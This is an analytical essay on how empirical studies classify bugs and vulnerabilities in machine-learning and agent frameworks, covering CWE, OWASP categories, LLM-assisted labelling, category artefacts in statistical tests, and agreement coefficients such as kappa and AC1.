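CWE is the obvious ready-made list for vulnerabilities. The levels of its main hierarchy for researchers are, from general to specific, pillar, class, base and variant. NIST classified the QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw as CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write), which is a base. Above it are the classes CWE-119 (operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer) and CWE-118 (incorrect access to an indexable resource), then the pillar CWE-664 (improper control of a resource through its lifetime). Below it are variants such as CWE-122 (heap buffer overflow).

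One team could label an overflow CWE-787 and another CWE-119, and both would be right. Counting bugs by CWE number therefore requires choosing one level of the hierarchy and moving every label to it. Some labels could still move to more than one place, because an entry can have several parents. A null-pointer dereference, in which a program uses a pointer that refers to nothing, belongs under both poor coding standards and failure to check for unusual conditions.

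Lai and colleagues matched their 3,049 records to 72 CWE types. Their table lists 65 types in seven pillars, so the 72 probably includes the pillars themselves. Nearly 9% of the records, or about 270, did not fit CWE well. The table contains nothing from CWE's other three pillars, which include improper access control. Dong and colleagues found recurring access-control flaws in AI servers, so the absence of these flaws from the table probably reflects the kind of software studied.

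The team describes its labelling as open coding, but its seven root causes match the seven pillars one for one. It mostly added deep-learning terms to the pillars' names. CWE's "Incorrect Calculation" became "Incorrect security-critical gradient calculation&operation", a category with 418 vulnerabilities. Gradients guide a model's training, but one example in the category is an integer overflow in OpenCV that an attacker triggers with an image. The new name makes an old, general mistake look specific to deep learning.

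CWE still has practical advantages. Anyone can look up what a number means, many CVE records already include one, and a team can compare its results with studies of browsers or operating systems. But CWE is a weak starting point for studying what is new about machine-learning bugs, because it predates most machine-learning libraries and researchers can record a new kind of mistake only as a poor fit for an existing category.

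### Adapting an inherited list

Many teams now combine the two approaches by starting from an earlier study's categories and changing them as they read. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs*, studied 250 bugs from each of four libraries: TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and Deeplearning4j. They started with general lists of root causes and symptoms from earlier work. Two authors then read the pull requests, added categories such as "Environment Incompatibility" and removed irrelevant ones. They corrected the lists further during labelling and ended with 13 root causes and 6 symptoms.

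The most frequent causes were incorrect algorithms (152 of 1,000), type errors (142), wrong configuration (134) and misuse of programming interfaces (118). Because the list came from studies of ordinary software, the team could compare these figures with those from earlier work. Configuration errors made up 13.4% of the bugs, compared with 5.7% in an earlier study of traditional machine-learning systems. In 84 of the 118 interface misuses, developers had called the wrong function or called a function incorrectly, whereas the most common problem in a well-known collection of Java misuses was a missing or redundant call. Such comparisons are the main benefit of reusing an existing list, but they are valid only if both studies defined the categories in the same way.

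Inherited categories make it harder to say which bugs are specific to machine learning. Chen and colleagues report that the four causes involving characteristics of deep learning libraries account for 50.2% of the bugs. They put a cause in this group if at least one of its subcategories was specific to deep learning. But 42 of the type errors concern ordinary variables, and 31 of the incorrect algorithms have nothing to do with deep learning. Without these 73, the figure is at most 43%. That still includes every environment incompatibility, and one of their examples of this cause is a fix for loading MXNet on different versions of a system.

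In 2025 two teams studied the same three frameworks for training very large models on many processors: DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) started with categories from earlier studies of deep-learning libraries and adapted them using a random 40% of their 308 bugs. They present four root causes as products of distributed computing: errors in allocating resources, in communication between machines, in handling tensors across machines, and in concurrency. Chen and colleagues had already listed concurrency errors as a root cause.

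Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, inherited only an outer structure, the stages of work from installation to inference (running the trained model), and filled it by open coding. They developed categories on half of their 849 issues and tested them on the rest in five rounds. They labelled any issue that didn't fit "Undecided" until they had discussed whether to add a category. The second half of the data produced 16 new categories of symptom, 18 of root cause and 12 of fix pattern. The finished taxonomy has 34 symptoms, 28 root causes and only 6 fix patterns, so the team must have merged many of the new fix patterns.

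The number of new categories therefore depends partly on how readily a team merges them, so it is an unreliable measure of progress. Ma and colleagues declared saturation when the fifth round added no new categories. That round had about 85 issues, so the rule of thumb gives an upper limit of about 3.5% on the share of issues in unseen categories. Their test was better than the one in the 2019 taxonomy because it covered the specific categories as well as the broad ones.

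The two datasets overlap little, if at all. Yu, Niu and colleagues required a linked code change, so they studied mistakes in the frameworks, while Ma and colleagues excluded issues with a linked code change in order to study users' problems. "Configuration error" is prominent in both, but the framework's developers had usually made the mistake in the first study, and the user had in the second.

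Researchers must judge how far to trust an older list, and two June 2025 studies of software for language models made opposite choices. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) extended categories from earlier deep-learning studies, while *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) built its taxonomy from scratch, arguing that no one had studied such engines before. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) argues that the older taxonomies are too coarse for faults that arise from the size and complexity of language models. It checked its new taxonomy in interviews with 11 users and 8 framework developers. A new taxonomy can fit the software better, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the bugs have changed or only their labels.

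### Labels from language models

Labelling takes weeks, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) found that agreement between models and people varied with the dataset and the task. Since then, two studies have measured how well models label bugs in machine-learning software.

*AutoEmpirical* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study of deep-learning software written in JavaScript. The researchers gave five models the study's finished taxonomy, with definitions, and the text of 684 issues that experts had already labelled. They did not ask the models to invent categories, because the names would probably have differed from the experts' and made scoring difficult. The best model for root causes, from Google's Gemini family, matched the experts on 49% of the issues. The work took about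 two hours.

The models saw no code, which the authors think may explain many of the errors. In the same project, the models also picked out fault reports from 500 candidates, half of them real faults, with a precision of roughly 70%, or three wrong acceptances for every seven right ones. The original study had 684 faults among 3,859 candidates, or about 4.6 irrelevant records for each fault. At the same error rates, the models would accept about 14 irrelevant records for every seven faults in that set, and precision would fall to about 33%.

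Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, gave a model more to work with. They labelled 1,268 bugs in software agents by hand, then built BugReAct, an agent that can search documentation and developer forums before it chooses a label. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BugReAct averaged 64% on bug type, root cause and effect. It scored 26% when every search returned "No results found". Access to documentation evidently helped a great deal, although the repeated failure message may also have misled the agent. Processing each post cost about one US cent.

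The paper's own figures don't support its claim that these labels are comparable to manual ones. On posts from the forums of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, BugReAct matched 39.4% of a person's labels when it saw only the question. It matched 59.3% when it also saw the replies that the person had marked as solutions, which a new record would not include. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of bug types and 97% of root causes. This agreement is somewhat inflated because the second person had seen the first one's labels, but the gap is large.

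Both studies tested models that have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so models available in late 2026 would probably score higher. A new model needs its own test, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) recommends a separate test for each new kind of label too, because agreement varies so much between tasks.

Other teams use models only to produce a first draft. In *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 summarise 123 bugs in the part of PyTorch that translates a Python program into a graph of operations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then helped group the bugs by cause, and two authors reviewed every label. The team reports that this took 80% less time, based on a single bug that took about an hour by hand and about ten minutes with the model. They don't report how often they changed the model's answer, so readers can't tell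 whether the reviewers corrected the drafts or mostly approved them.

Some recent projects still rely on people alone for their reference labels. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) had three people independently mark the faulty code for each bug, and uses a model-assisted process only to extend the collection. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failure reports, labelled by hand partly to keep a model's random biases out of the data.

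Errors of this kind distort published shares. Suppose that 30% of bugs are API misuse, that a model recognises half of them, and that it wrongly gives this label to 10% of all other bugs. It will report a share of

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

Labelling ten times as many bugs would give 22% again, with a smaller margin of error. Epidemiologists, who face the same problem with imperfect medical tests, correct for it:

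true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.30. Researchers need the two error rates for each category, rather than a single accuracy figure such as 49%, and can estimate them by labelling a random subset by hand.

No correction can recover a category that is missing from the list. A model that must choose from the list will label every record, including those that fit no category, so the taxonomy will look saturated from the start. The "Undecided" label that Ma and colleagues used for human readers would work for models too, and people could resume open coding with the records that receive it.

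## Where root-cause labels break down

Even when the list of categories is final, a bug can fit more than one. The cause of the QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw can accurately be described as a missing check for values of `axis` below −1, a logic error in the existing check, or an incomplete fix of the 2020 vulnerability. If a study records only one cause per bug, choices like this can decide which cause comes first in its published ranking.

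### One sample, labelled twice

Shiri Harzevili and colleagues labelled nearly the same vulnerability records twice, revising their list of root causes in between, so their two versions show how much a ranking can depend on its categories. The 2022 preprint covers 596 vulnerabilities from five libraries. The 2023 paper covers 595 from the same five, with one fewer for NumPy, and adds 88 from SciPy and mlpack.

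In the preprint, the most common cause in the Data Type group is "numerical precision error" (94 cases), which covers variables and tensors whose type allows too small or too large a range of values. "Tensor property issue" is second, with 73. The paper drops the numerical precision category, and the cases in it seem to have gone mainly into four narrower ones. The middle column is reconstructed from the definitions because the authors do not publish a conversion table.

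| Category in the 2023 paper | Probable source in the preprint | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of validating tensor and array properties | Tensor property issue | 73 |
| Using an improper data type | Improper data type, incorrect type conversion | 49 |
| Integer variable range issue | Numerical precision error | 44 |
| Lack of overflow checking | Numerical precision error | 29 |
| Float variable range issue | Numerical precision error | 11 |
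| Dates outside the range pandas can store | Numerical precision error | 9 |

Missing validation has a count of 73 in both versions, but it now leads the group because the later version splits the preprint's leading category into four. Adding those four together gives 93 and restores the preprint's order.

Missing validation is the most frequent root cause in two libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch. When the range-related categories are merged, it stays first only in TensorFlow. TensorFlow has 42 cases of missing validation and 32 in the four range-related categories combined, and the preprint has the same order. PyTorch has 14 cases of missing validation, more than in any single range-related category but fewer than the 16 in those categories combined.

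The ranking of the broad groups is just as fragile. Data Type has 215 cases and Memory has 208, so moving four records from Data Type to Memory would reverse the order. Missing validation makes up a third of the Data Type group but fits there poorly. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues attribute the group's lead to developers' confusion over the ranges of integer and float variables, which has little to do with forgetting to check a tensor's shape. If missing validation formed its own group, Data Type would fall to 142 cases and Memory would lead by a wide margin.

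Splitting a category can also make the software itself seem to have changed. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examines 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, which are frameworks for building software agents. It attributes 3.9% of the bugs to misuse of programming interfaces, compares this with 24.7% in an earlier study of language-model libraries, and describes a structural shift.

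But they had also created a category separate from interface misuse, called Model-Related Fault, for mismatches between a framework and the model it calls. This category contains 11.7% of the bugs, and the two together contain 15.6%, so the new category alone could account for more than half of the apparent fall.

One bug studied by Zhang and colleagues fits more than one of their categories. AutoGen sent several system messages, which contain standing instructions, to one of Google's Gemini models, and the model responded only to the last. The developers fixed this by merging the messages. Zhang and colleagues count the bug as a model-related fault, but it would also fit interface misuse, because AutoGen broke a rule of the service it was calling, or missing case handling, because the framework lacked code for this kind of model.

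### The same mistake in different groups

Lai and colleagues sorted their 3,049 records into seven root causes. For each root cause, the table lists the mistakes it covers and the group they would probably belong to in the seven-library study.

| Root cause in Lai and colleagues | Mistakes it covers | Probable group in Shiri Harzevili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient computational resource control (950 records) | Unchecked tensor shapes and parameters, misuse of memory buffers, use of memory after its release | Data Type or Memory |
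| Incorrect security-critical gradient calculation and operation (418) | Division by zero, integer overflow and underflow | Mostly Data Type |
| Insufficient control flow management in parallel computation (112) | Race conditions, unhandled exceptions | Concurrency or Business Logic |
| Lack of protection mechanism | Insufficient verification that data are authentic | No clear match |
| Improper corner-case handling | Unusual label values, a weight pointer set to null | Business Logic, Data Type or Memory |
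| Input/output neutralization | Input of the wrong type or quantity | Data Type |
| Improper adherence to coding rules | Dead code, null-pointer dereference, reliance on an uncontrolled component | Memory, for null pointers |

Null-pointer dereferences show the disagreement most clearly. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues classify one as a memory problem because the program touches an address it cannot use. Lai and colleagues classify it as a coding-rule violation, which matches one of its parent categories in CWE. But they put their own null-pointer examples in two different groups. A TensorFlow vulnerability in which a crafted model causes a null-pointer dereference illustrates the coding-rules group, while a Caffe change that handles a null weight pointer illustrates corner cases.

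How vulnerabilities are grouped into types affects the main result of the seven-library study. Memory is the largest type, with 226 vulnerabilities to Numeric's 198. It includes 51 null-pointer dereferences and 36 infinite loops, and CWE classes infinite loops as control-flow faults. Moving either group to its CWE category would make Numeric the largest type.

Missing validation is even harder to compare across the two studies. In Lai and colleagues' scheme, failure to check a tensor's shape counts as poor resource control, while failure to check an input's type or quantity counts as poor neutralization. The QuantizeAndDequantizeV2 flaw could go in either group, or count as a corner case because −2 is an unusual value for `axis`. Readers therefore can't work out from the seven totals how many of the 3,049 vulnerabilities better input checks would have stopped, though that number would interest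 developers more than any of the totals.

Differences in root-cause labels also complicate comparisons with ordinary software. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues note that "semantic" mistakes, in which code does not do what its developers intended, made up as much as 87% of the cases in one study of traditional software and 52.5% in another. They conclude that machine-learning libraries follow a different pattern, with Data Type as the leading cause, but their list of causes has no semantic category. Their Data Type, Business Logic and API groups hold 381 of the 683 records (56%), and most of these would probably have counted as semantic in the older studies. If so, the libraries are similar to the software in the second study.

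### Causes that restate effects or repairs

Root causes and symptoms should be recorded separately so that researchers can study which causes lead to which symptoms. Islam and colleagues blur this distinction in two of their ten root causes. "Incorrect model parameter or structure" and "structural inefficiency" both refer to mistakes in building a model, but the study defines the first as leading to a crash and the second as leading to bad performance. These two main causes account for more than 43% of the bugs in the study.

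In one example from Islam and colleagues, a Keras user's model stayed at about 55% accuracy as training continued. An expert solved the problem by suggesting a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The user had chosen an unsuitable training setting, which seems to fit the label "incorrect parameter", but Islam and colleagues classify the cause as structural inefficiency because the program kept running. If the same choice had stopped the program, they would have labeled the cause differently. A table of causes against effects would then show a strong relationship created by the definitions.

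The earlier study of language-model libraries classified import errors as a root cause of crashes, whereas Zhang and colleagues classify them as a symptom of failed initialization. They report that import errors account for 7.3% of their bugs, compared with 3.5% in the earlier data, and infer that such problems have become more common. They may be right, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a count by symptom includes bugs that another team would have classified by whatever caused the import error.

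A root-cause label can also just restate the fix. Researchers who work from fixing commits often see a patch add a check and infer that the cause was a missing check. In the paper by Shiri Harzevili and colleagues, the numbers for that cause and for the corresponding fix pattern are almost the same in every library.

| Library | Cause: tensor or array properties not validated | Fix: check added for tensor or array properties |
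|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 42 | 45 |
| PyTorch | 14 | 14 |
| NumPy | 14 | 14 |
| mlpack | 2 | 2 |
| pandas | 1 | 2 |
| SciPy | 0 | 1 |
| scikit-learn | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 73 | 78 |

In the preprint, the same comparison for five libraries gives 73 causes and 102 fixes. The two counts are closer in the revision, perhaps because the authors corrected mistakes or began inferring one label from the other. Either way, the conclusion that developers can overcome missing validation by adding a check is close to a restatement of the root cause.

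Root-cause labels can hide the similarity between bugs that were fixed in different ways, as with two integer overflows in TensorFlow. In one, a developer had stored the number of elements in a tensor as a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. The fix changed the type to 64 bits, and the paper describes the flaw as a variable with too small a range. In the other, the code for joining tensors along one dimension added up sizes that could exceed the same limit. The developer kept the 32-bit type and added a check that rejects oversized results, and the paper describes the flaw as a lack of checking.

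In both cases, someone had wrongly assumed that a size would fit in 32 bits. The developers repaired the bugs differently, and the labels were based on the repairs. A study of this kind measures how developers fix bugs more directly than why they make them, which is still useful to someone building a repair tool.

### Testing whether labels go together

Researchers often use statistical tests to find out whether particular causes, symptoms and components occur together. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their 409 bugs one of five broad root causes, one of nine symptoms and one of six components. For each pair of these dimensions they ran a chi-squared test of independence, which compares the number of bugs in every combination with the number to expect if the two labels were unrelated:

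expected = row total × column total ÷ all bugs

χ² = sum over all combinations of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

For example, 47 bugs have a dependency or environment fault as their root cause, and 47 have an initialization failure as their symptom. If the labels were unrelated, about 47 × 47 ÷ 409 = 5.4 bugs would have both. Actually, 30 have both, so this combination adds (30 − 5.4)² ÷ 5.4 = 112 to χ².

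The value of χ² grows with the number of bugs, which makes it a poor measure of how strong a relationship is. Cramér's V rescales it to run from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one label determines the other):

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of bugs and *k* is the number of categories in whichever dimension has fewer. For cause and symptom, V = √(241.19 ÷ (409 × 4)) = 0.384.

| Pair | χ² | Cramér's V | Strength on the authors' scale |
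|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause and component | 472.56 | 0.537 | Strong |
| Root cause and symptom | 241.19 | 0.384 | Strong |
| Symptom and component | 171.16 | 0.289 | Moderate |

All three results are significant (p < 0.001), so unrelated labels would almost never produce them by chance. The test cannot show whether the relationship comes from the software or from how the labels are defined.

The pairing of dependency faults with initialization failures accounts for 46% of the χ² for cause and symptom. The paper defines initialization failures as involving import, installation or syntax errors, and dependency faults as including missing packages and faulty module exports. A missing package usually causes an error when a program tries to import it, so the two definitions describe the beginning and end of one event.

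Documentation has an even larger effect. It appears as a root cause (51 bugs, mostly incorrect examples) and as a component (54 bugs). Documentation mistakes are naturally located in the documentation, and if nearly all 51 are, this pair accounts for more than half of the χ² for cause and component. Zhang and colleagues leave documentation out of their list of notable pairs, but their published V of 0.537 can be reproduced only by including all 409 bugs. A rough reconstruction from the published counts suggests that V would drop to about 0.3 without the documentation bugs.

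Definitions also partly explain some of the remaining pairs. The authors find that bugs in the orchestration layer, which coordinates agents and tasks, often appear as an unexpected execution sequence. They define this symptom as a departure from the intended order of agents or tasks, so it would be expected mainly in that layer. General programming faults account for 52 of the 62 bugs in the layer that runs tools and code, but few other labels are available for a bug in a tool, because the agent-specific causes concern models, context and orchestration.

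With 409 bugs spread over 5 × 9 = 45 combinations of cause and symptom, 27 combinations have an expected count below 5, which makes the usual calculation of the p-value unreliable. This hardly matters here because the relationship between cause and symptom is strong, but it could matter for a weaker one. Even if causes and symptoms were unrelated, Cramér's V would typically be about 0.14 in a sample of this size, which counts as a weak association on the paper's scale.

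A test that finds no significant difference can also mislead. Islam and colleagues compared bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub using a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. Where the test found no significant difference, they concluded that the two sources had similar patterns. But "API change" was the root cause of 7% of Keras bugs and 9% of TensorFlow bugs on Stack Overflow, compared with 51% and 58% on GitHub.

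The test still gave p = 0.25 because it compared only five percentages, one per library, with five others that varied enormously. With so few numbers, a test can miss a sevenfold difference. The test did not detect a difference in API changes, but the figures for the two largest libraries suggest that one exists.

Similarity scores also depend on the number of categories. Zhang and colleagues compared the frameworks they studied by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two frameworks have identical shares of bugs in every category and 0 when they have no category in common. The scores were 0.80 to 0.88 for root causes and 0.62 to 0.81 for components. Merging categories never lowers the score, and nearly all software would look alike if every bug were labeled either "programming mistake" or "other".

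### The same advisories under two lists

Shifat and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the same advisories. They counted the CWE numbers on all 295 advisories found by their keyword search, including 35 for packages unrelated to language models. For the random sample of 100, two people also assigned categories from a list of ten risks in language-model applications published by OWASP, a software-security non-profit.

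Under CWE, the results look like those for ordinary web software. The most frequent of the 99 weakness types was code injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a program (24 advisories). Command injection and unsafe loading of stored objects followed with 22 each. The study found no weakness specific to language models. Here too, the ranking depends on how finely the types are divided. CWE has a separate type for operating-system command injection, a special case of command injection, with 19 advisories. Combining the two could give as many as 41 advisories, well ahead of code injection, but the total would be lower if some advisories have both labels.

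Under the OWASP list, the same kind of advisory seems to tell a different story:

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The two lists classify different aspects of a vulnerability. In one advisory, an attacker's text influences the arguments that a model passes to a tool, and the software sends those arguments, unrestricted, to a function that runs commands. The applicable OWASP categories are prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, while a CWE label records the unsafe command. Fixing any one of these problems might have stopped the attack. The tool's developer will want to know about the unsafe command,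 and the application's designer will want to know that a model could reach it.

The finding that CWE reveals nothing new therefore needs some care, because a ready-made list can show a new kind of mistake only as a poor fit or as a familiar type reached in an unfamiliar way. Shifat and colleagues make a similar point when they call the two lists complementary. They have strong evidence that most of the code-level mistakes are familiar, but it can't show whether the existing categories cover everything that went wrong.

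The OWASP list's supply-chain category covers risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. A library maintainer's coding mistake is a supply-chain risk for everyone who installs the library, so almost any advisory about a reusable package could qualify. The 44 advisories in this category carry 37 different CWE types, so the category is a poor guide to what a developer did wrong.

Percentages also work differently when a record can have several labels. In this sample, 37 advisories have more than one label, and the shares add up to 136%. A reader can't subtract supply chain's 44% from 100% to find the share with other causes, or compare it with the 31.4% for Data Type in a study that allowed one cause per record.

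The published counts also suggest that the annotators labeled about 17 advisories "miscellaneous", the label they used when none of the ten categories applied. Judging by how often pairs of categories occurred together, the 37 advisories with several labels account for about 90 of the 136 category labels, which leaves roughly 46 for the 63 advisories with only one label.

When a bug fits several categories, forcing it into one makes the counts depend on the rule for choosing. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Du, Sui and colleagues (2022) found that some bugs had several effects. To avoid counting these bugs twice, they ranked the effects in the order crash, hang, failed operation, wrong output and warning, and used the highest-ranked one. In one TensorFlow report, sessions timed out and the program then got stuck forever while saving a model, which the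 rule classifies as a crash. More than half of the bugs in all three frameworks they studied were classified as crashes, partly because that category included every mixed case with a crash.

### The mistake and the process behind it

Every classification so far describes a mistake in code or its consequences, but a developer who wants to prevent the next mistake may also need to know why nobody caught this one. The 2021 `axis` flaw was a condition that accepted −2. An earlier repair had probably introduced the condition, which then passed review, and the tests did not include −2 or did not run. A fixing commit shows the faulty condition but rarely shows how it was introduced or why review and testing missed it.

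Software engineers at IBM introduced Orthogonal Defect Classification in the early 1990s. The developer who repairs a defect chooses one of a small number of types, such as function, interface, checking, assignment or timing, and notes whether something was missing or incorrect. The person who found the defect records its trigger, the condition that exposed it. "Orthogonal" means that the types should not overlap. Each type is associated with a stage of development, so many function defects late in testing probably mean that the software was badly designed, whereas checking and assignment defects point to the coding stage.

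The scheme derives a defect's type from its repair, as the library studies often do, but it does so openly and for a purpose that suits this method. It would class the 2021 `axis` flaw as an incorrect check, and could class the 2020 one as a missing check because normal builds left the check out. A count under "lack of validation" does not separate the two. However, the scheme depends on people who took part in the work. A researcher who reads a public commit years later can usually recover the type, but often has to guess the trigger and has no record of when the project's own tests should have caught the defect.

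Zhang and colleagues provide some public evidence about process by checking whether each bug fix came with a test. Developers included one in 181 of the 409 cases (44%), or 51% excluding documentation bugs. The figure was 66% for orchestration, 47% for the layer that connects a framework to its models, and 31% for infrastructure. These numbers describe how developers repaired bugs, not how they introduced them, but a bug can return more easily if its fix has no test.

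Du and colleagues looked for regressions, bugs that break something that used to work. The label describes how a bug arrived, and any kind of coding mistake can cause one. They found 86 regressions among 953 bugs in TensorFlow (9%), 53 among 391 in MXNet (14%) and 10 among 208 in PaddlePaddle (5%). Earlier studies had found about 50% in the Linux kernel and in Google's Chromium browser. Du and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the frameworks having had few releases, since people often discover a regression when they upgrade. Another possible reason is that the study relied on what bug reporters wrote, and someone who never used the older version may not know that a feature once worked.

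### Repeatable and elusive bugs

Bugs also differ in how reliably they can be triggered. A Bohrbug appears whenever a well-defined set of conditions occurs. A Mandelbug has such complicated conditions that the same actions may cause a failure one time and not the next. Ageing-related bugs, a type of Mandelbug, make a program fail more often or slow down the longer it runs.

Du and colleagues applied this division to TensorFlow, MXNet and PaddlePaddle. They started from 3,555 closed reports that developers had labelled as bugs and kept the 1,552 they judged to describe actual bugs, excluding feature requests, documentation problems, build errors and duplicates.

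| | TensorFlow | MXNet | PaddlePaddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bugs | 953 | 391 | 208 |
| Bohrbugs | 745 (78%) | 270 (69%) | 152 (73%) |
| Ageing-related Mandelbugs | 88 (9%) | 34 (9%) | 19 (9%) |
| Other Mandelbugs | 69 (7%) | 80 (20%) | 28 (13%) |
| Not enough information | 51 (5%) | 7 (2%) | 9 (4%) |
| Median days to close, Bohrbugs | 33.6 | 27.4 | 7.2 |
| Median days to close, Mandelbugs | 69.2 | 42.2 | 37.8 |

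This division is useful to testers in a way that a root cause often isn't, because running the right input once will expose a Bohrbug, while a Mandelbug may require many runs, different timing or a long session. But a bug can fit more than one category. One of the paper's examples of an ageing-related bug is an MXNet function that computed a sum of squares in 16-bit numbers, which overflowed and produced an invalid result. The paper classes it as ageing-related because errors accumulate in the sum. But the function would fail every time on the same array, however recently the program had started, so it also meets the paper's definition of a Bohrbug.

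The circularity problem returns as well. Du and colleagues measured the relationship between types and root causes by lift:

lift = share of bugs with both labels ÷ (share with one label × share with the other)

A lift of 1 means that the labels are unrelated, and higher values mean that they occur together more often than by chance. For ageing-related bugs and memory errors, the lift was 9.25 in TensorFlow, 9.14 in MXNet and 6.55 in PaddlePaddle. According to the paper, one subtype of ageing-related bug covers those caused by poor memory management. That subtype has 74, 17 and 10 bugs in the three frameworks, the same as the numbers of ageing-related bugs with memory as their root cause. The lift seems to be high because both labels record the same fact.

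The paper misprints the lift between Bohrbugs and semantic mistakes in PaddlePaddle as 14.84. Of the 199 bugs classified there, 152 were Bohrbugs, 133 had a semantic cause and 119 were both, so the lift is (119 ÷ 199) ÷ ((152 ÷ 199) × (133 ÷ 199)) = 1.17. Since 76% of the bugs were Bohrbugs, no root cause could have a lift above about 1.3 with them.

The difference in repair times is better evidence, because the dates on a report do not depend on how anyone defined a Mandelbug. The median Mandelbug took longer to close in all three frameworks: 1.5 times as long in MXNet, 2 times in TensorFlow and 5 times in PaddlePaddle. Developers have to reproduce a bug before they can be confident they have fixed it, and elusive bugs are slow to reproduce.

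Zhang and colleagues recorded triggers in more detail for the 273 agent-framework bugs with enough information. Of these, 92% involved a particular configuration, such as the choice of model or the definition of a tool, 37% involved an operation such as calling a tool or saving a component, and 21% involved a feature of the input. A bug could have several triggers. The AutoGen bug with several system messages occurred only with a particular model behind a particular client. Testers can use that detail to decide what to try, but neither "model-related fault" nor "interface misuse" includes it.

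Trigger labels miss some bugs, as root-cause labels do to a lesser degree. Du and colleagues set aside 445 reports as invalid, in part because developers could not reproduce the problem from the information given. Elusive bugs are most likely to be among these reports, which outnumber the 318 Mandelbugs the study identified.

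## Measuring agreement between raters

Two careful readers can put the same bug in different categories. To measure how often this happens, researchers have two people label the same records separately, then compare the labels. In the seven-library study, for example, Data Type's narrow lead over Memory means little if the readers disagreed on dozens of records.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of records to which both raters gave the same label. It is misleading when one label is very common, because two raters who choose that label nearly every time will often agree even if they don't read the records. Most studies therefore report a coefficient that corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

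### Kappa and AC1

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the raw agreement. A kappa of 1 means that the raters always agreed, 0 means that they agreed no more than chance would predict, and a negative value means that they agreed less. Cohen defined chance agreement as the agreement that two raters would reach if each gave out labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. For a yes/no label:

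chance agreement for kappa = (yes share of rater 1 × yes share of rater 2) + (no share of rater 1 × no share of rater 2)

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed another coefficient, AC1. It has the same outer formula but a different estimate of chance:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*)

Here *q* is the average of the two raters' shares of yes labels. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, justify the formula by reasoning that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify something, so only some of their agreement can be luck. For more than two categories, *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives the general version, in which each category's share of all labels is multiplied by one minus that share, and the sum of these products is divided by the number of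 categories minus one.

The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose two raters judge whether each record in two samples of 100 is a vulnerability, and they agree on 92 records in each sample. Nearly all the records in the first sample are vulnerabilities, and about half of those in the second are.

| | Lopsided sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 46 |
| Both say no | 2 | 46 |
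| Only rater 1 says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only rater 2 says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.887 | 0.500 |
| **Kappa** | **0.29** | **0.84** |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| **AC1** | **0.91** | **0.84** |

In the lopsided sample, each rater says yes 94 times, so the steps are:

chance agreement for kappa = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

kappa = (0.92 − 0.887) ÷ (1 − 0.887) = 0.29

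chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113

AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113) = 0.91

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most records, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. It arises when nearly every record has the same label, because kappa's estimate of chance agreement then approaches 1 and leaves the raters little room to do better. AC1's estimate of chance agreement approaches 0, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

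Wongpakaran and colleagues found the paradox in data from pairs of clinicians who interviewed 67 psychiatric patients. One pair assessed eight patients for avoidant personality disorder and agreed on seven, none of whom they diagnosed with it. Their raw agreement was 88% and their AC1 was 0.86, but their kappa was 0 because one clinician never gave the diagnosis.

### Which coefficient to believe

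Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, conclude that AC1 is superior because it is more stable and stays close to the raw agreement. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also argue for AC1, using three evaluators' judgments of 57 medical trials. But staying close to the raw agreement is a questionable advantage for a coefficient meant to correct it for chance. Two people who ticked yes at random on 94% of records without reading them would agree on about 89% of them, with a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.87.

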